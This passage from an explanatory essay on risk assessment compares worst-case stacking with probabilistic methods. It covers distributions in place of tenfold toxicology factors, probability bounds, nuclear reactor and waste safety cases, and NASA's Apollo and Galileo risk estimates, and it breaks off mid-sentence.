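Using tiers can make results harder to explain. An assessment may include a worst-case figure for one route of exposure and a simulated one for another, and the two are not comparable. EPA also warns that the public may lose confidence in a decision if it seems to depend on the assessor's budget.

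### Distributions in place of tenfold factors

Toxicologists can treat their safety factors the same way. They give the true ratio behind each factor a probability distribution, multiply the distributions together and find the dose that meets a stated goal, rather than dividing an animal dose by a fixed 10 for each gap in knowledge.

Suppose animals show no harm at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The default method divides this dose by 10 to account for differences between animals and people, and by 10 again for differences among people, which gives a safe daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram.

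For the probabilistic version, suppose the typical person is more sensitive than the animals by a factor with a median of 3.2 and a 95th percentile of 10. That range describes uncertainty. Sensitivity also varies from person to person. Its geometric standard deviation is probably about 2, with a 5% chance that it is above 3. These assumptions are invented too, and they give the following results:

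| Share of people to protect | Divisor for 95% confidence | Safe dose (milligrams) | Confidence if the divisor is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70 | 1.4 | 98% |
| 99.9% | 148 | 0.7 | 90% |

So the default is too cautious for the first goal and not cautious enough for the second. Critics and defenders of the tenfold factors could both be right if they had different people in mind. The probabilistic version requires someone to decide which people to protect and how confident to be, while a divisor of 100 leaves both unspecified.

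This approach needs data on how much sensitivity varies between people, which toxicologists lack for most new chemicals. They would have to borrow the distribution from better-studied chemicals and assume that the new one resembles them. Toxicologists who use a fixed factor make much the same assumption, but less visibly.

### Probability bounds

When an assessor does not know enough to choose a distribution, a common convention dating back to the mathematician Laplace is to treat all values between the minimum and the maximum as equally likely. Ferson and colleagues reject this because not knowing the probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal. They compare using default distributions to wishful thinking.

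They propose instead to calculate with every distribution that fits the facts. Suppose an assessor knows only that people stay at an address for between 0 and 70 years, with a mean of 15. By their formula, the share who stay 45 years or longer can be at most (15 − 0) / (45 − 0), or a third. That would happen if a third of people stayed exactly 45 years and everyone else left at once. The lognormal distribution in the earlier example puts the share at 5%, and the whole difference comes from assuming a shape for the distribution.

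The calculation carries such limits through each addition or multiplication and produces an upper and a lower limit on the probability of every possible result. Ferson and colleagues added four poorly known quantities this way. The mean of the total had to be between 1.4 and 2.3, and the total itself between about 0.5 and 3. Extreme totals could be much more likely than they appeared to be when each quantity was given a single conventional distribution.

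The method also works if the assessor knows nothing about how the inputs depend on each other. In the well example, suppose the distributions are right and water intake is fixed at its mean, but the dependence between concentration and years is unknown. The 95th percentile of the amount swallowed could then be anywhere from about 42 to 2,240 milligrams. If concentration and years were independent, it would be 457 milligrams.

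The upper end of that range is slightly higher than the full stack of 2,143. Ferson and colleagues thought their results seemed less excessive than many worst-case analyses, but their example assumed independence. Without that assumption, the bounds can be as high as the stack they are meant to replace. They are still more informative, because the gap between the lower and upper limits shows how little the assessor knows. An official who sees a range of 42 to 2,240 has a reason to pay for data on whether long-term residents have worse wells.

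Bounds don't show which part of the range is more likely, so they are a poor basis for an expected value. The version that Ferson and colleagues described could treat inputs as independent or make no assumption about how they were related, but it could not use a known correlation. It also could not account for uncertainty about whether the assessor had chosen the right equation.

### Reactors, waste stores and spacecraft

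Nuclear regulators moved from worst cases to probabilities because they could no longer rely on containment. They had argued that physical barriers would contain even the most serious reactor accident, but in 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators then had to show that such an accident was sufficiently unlikely, which required estimating its probability.

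In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of reactor accident risk. Critics attacked its figures, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic breakdowns on which regulators had concentrated. A single worst-case scenario could not have revealed this, because it contains no information about which causes are common. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such minor failures. It showed that even disputed estimates can direct attention to the right causes, though it did not show that the study's probabilities were accurate.

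British practice still uses conservative estimates alongside probabilistic ones. The Safety Case Forum guide requires caution when engineers check whether a plant can withstand the faults it was designed for, and recommends best estimates when they calculate the overall risk. It calls for a cautious result without requiring every input to be cautious.

One operator calculated both worst-case and best-estimate radiation doses and found that they differed by a factor of about 200. A review found that even the best estimate was cautious enough to serve as the conservative figure. At another site, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed a system to lock the door whenever fuel was there. When they tested it, the door still opened because the real radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

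The guide's most practical alternative is to assess the extreme cases separately. In one set of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, the mean radioactivity was 0.3 gigabecquerels, the 99th percentile was 3.4 and the highest value was 29. Treating every consignment like the worst one would overstate the average about a hundredfold, while using the mean would ignore the few dangerous ones. Engineers can instead assess the top 1% separately and, if they can identify those consignments, give them extra protection. If they can't, they can still treat an accident involving one of them as a hundredth as likely as an accident involving any consignment.

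Excess caution can also increase danger. The guide describes how overestimating the risk of an accident may lead to more inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation, or may delay the removal of old waste.

Engineers on NASA's Apollo programme reportedly combined the failure rates of individual parts and put the chance of a successful Moon landing at about 5%. NASA staff remembered this figure, but a later search found no written study. George Mueller, NASA's head of crewed spaceflight, ordered a new estimate based on the major events of the mission, which gave a 90% chance of landing and a 99% chance of the crew returning safely. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. If the chance had been 5% each time, the probability of doing at least that well would have been about 1 in 10 million.

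Very small errors can produce such a gap. If a mission needs 3,000 parts to work, and each is 99.9965% reliable, all of them will work 90% of the time. An engineer would think it trivial to round each part's reliability down to 99.9%, but doing so lowers the figure to 5%.

Conservative assumptions also made risk estimates hard to compare in 1989, when NASA was preparing to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered spacecraft, towards Jupiter. Opponents went to court, pointing out that an independent review panel had estimated some of the risks at 10 to 20 times NASA's published figures. The judge allowed the launch because both sets of estimates were small. The panel had used conservative assumptions, and so had the Department of Energy in its own safety analysis. Nobody could tell how much of the difference between their results came from disagreement about the spacecraft and how much from the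 margins each had added.
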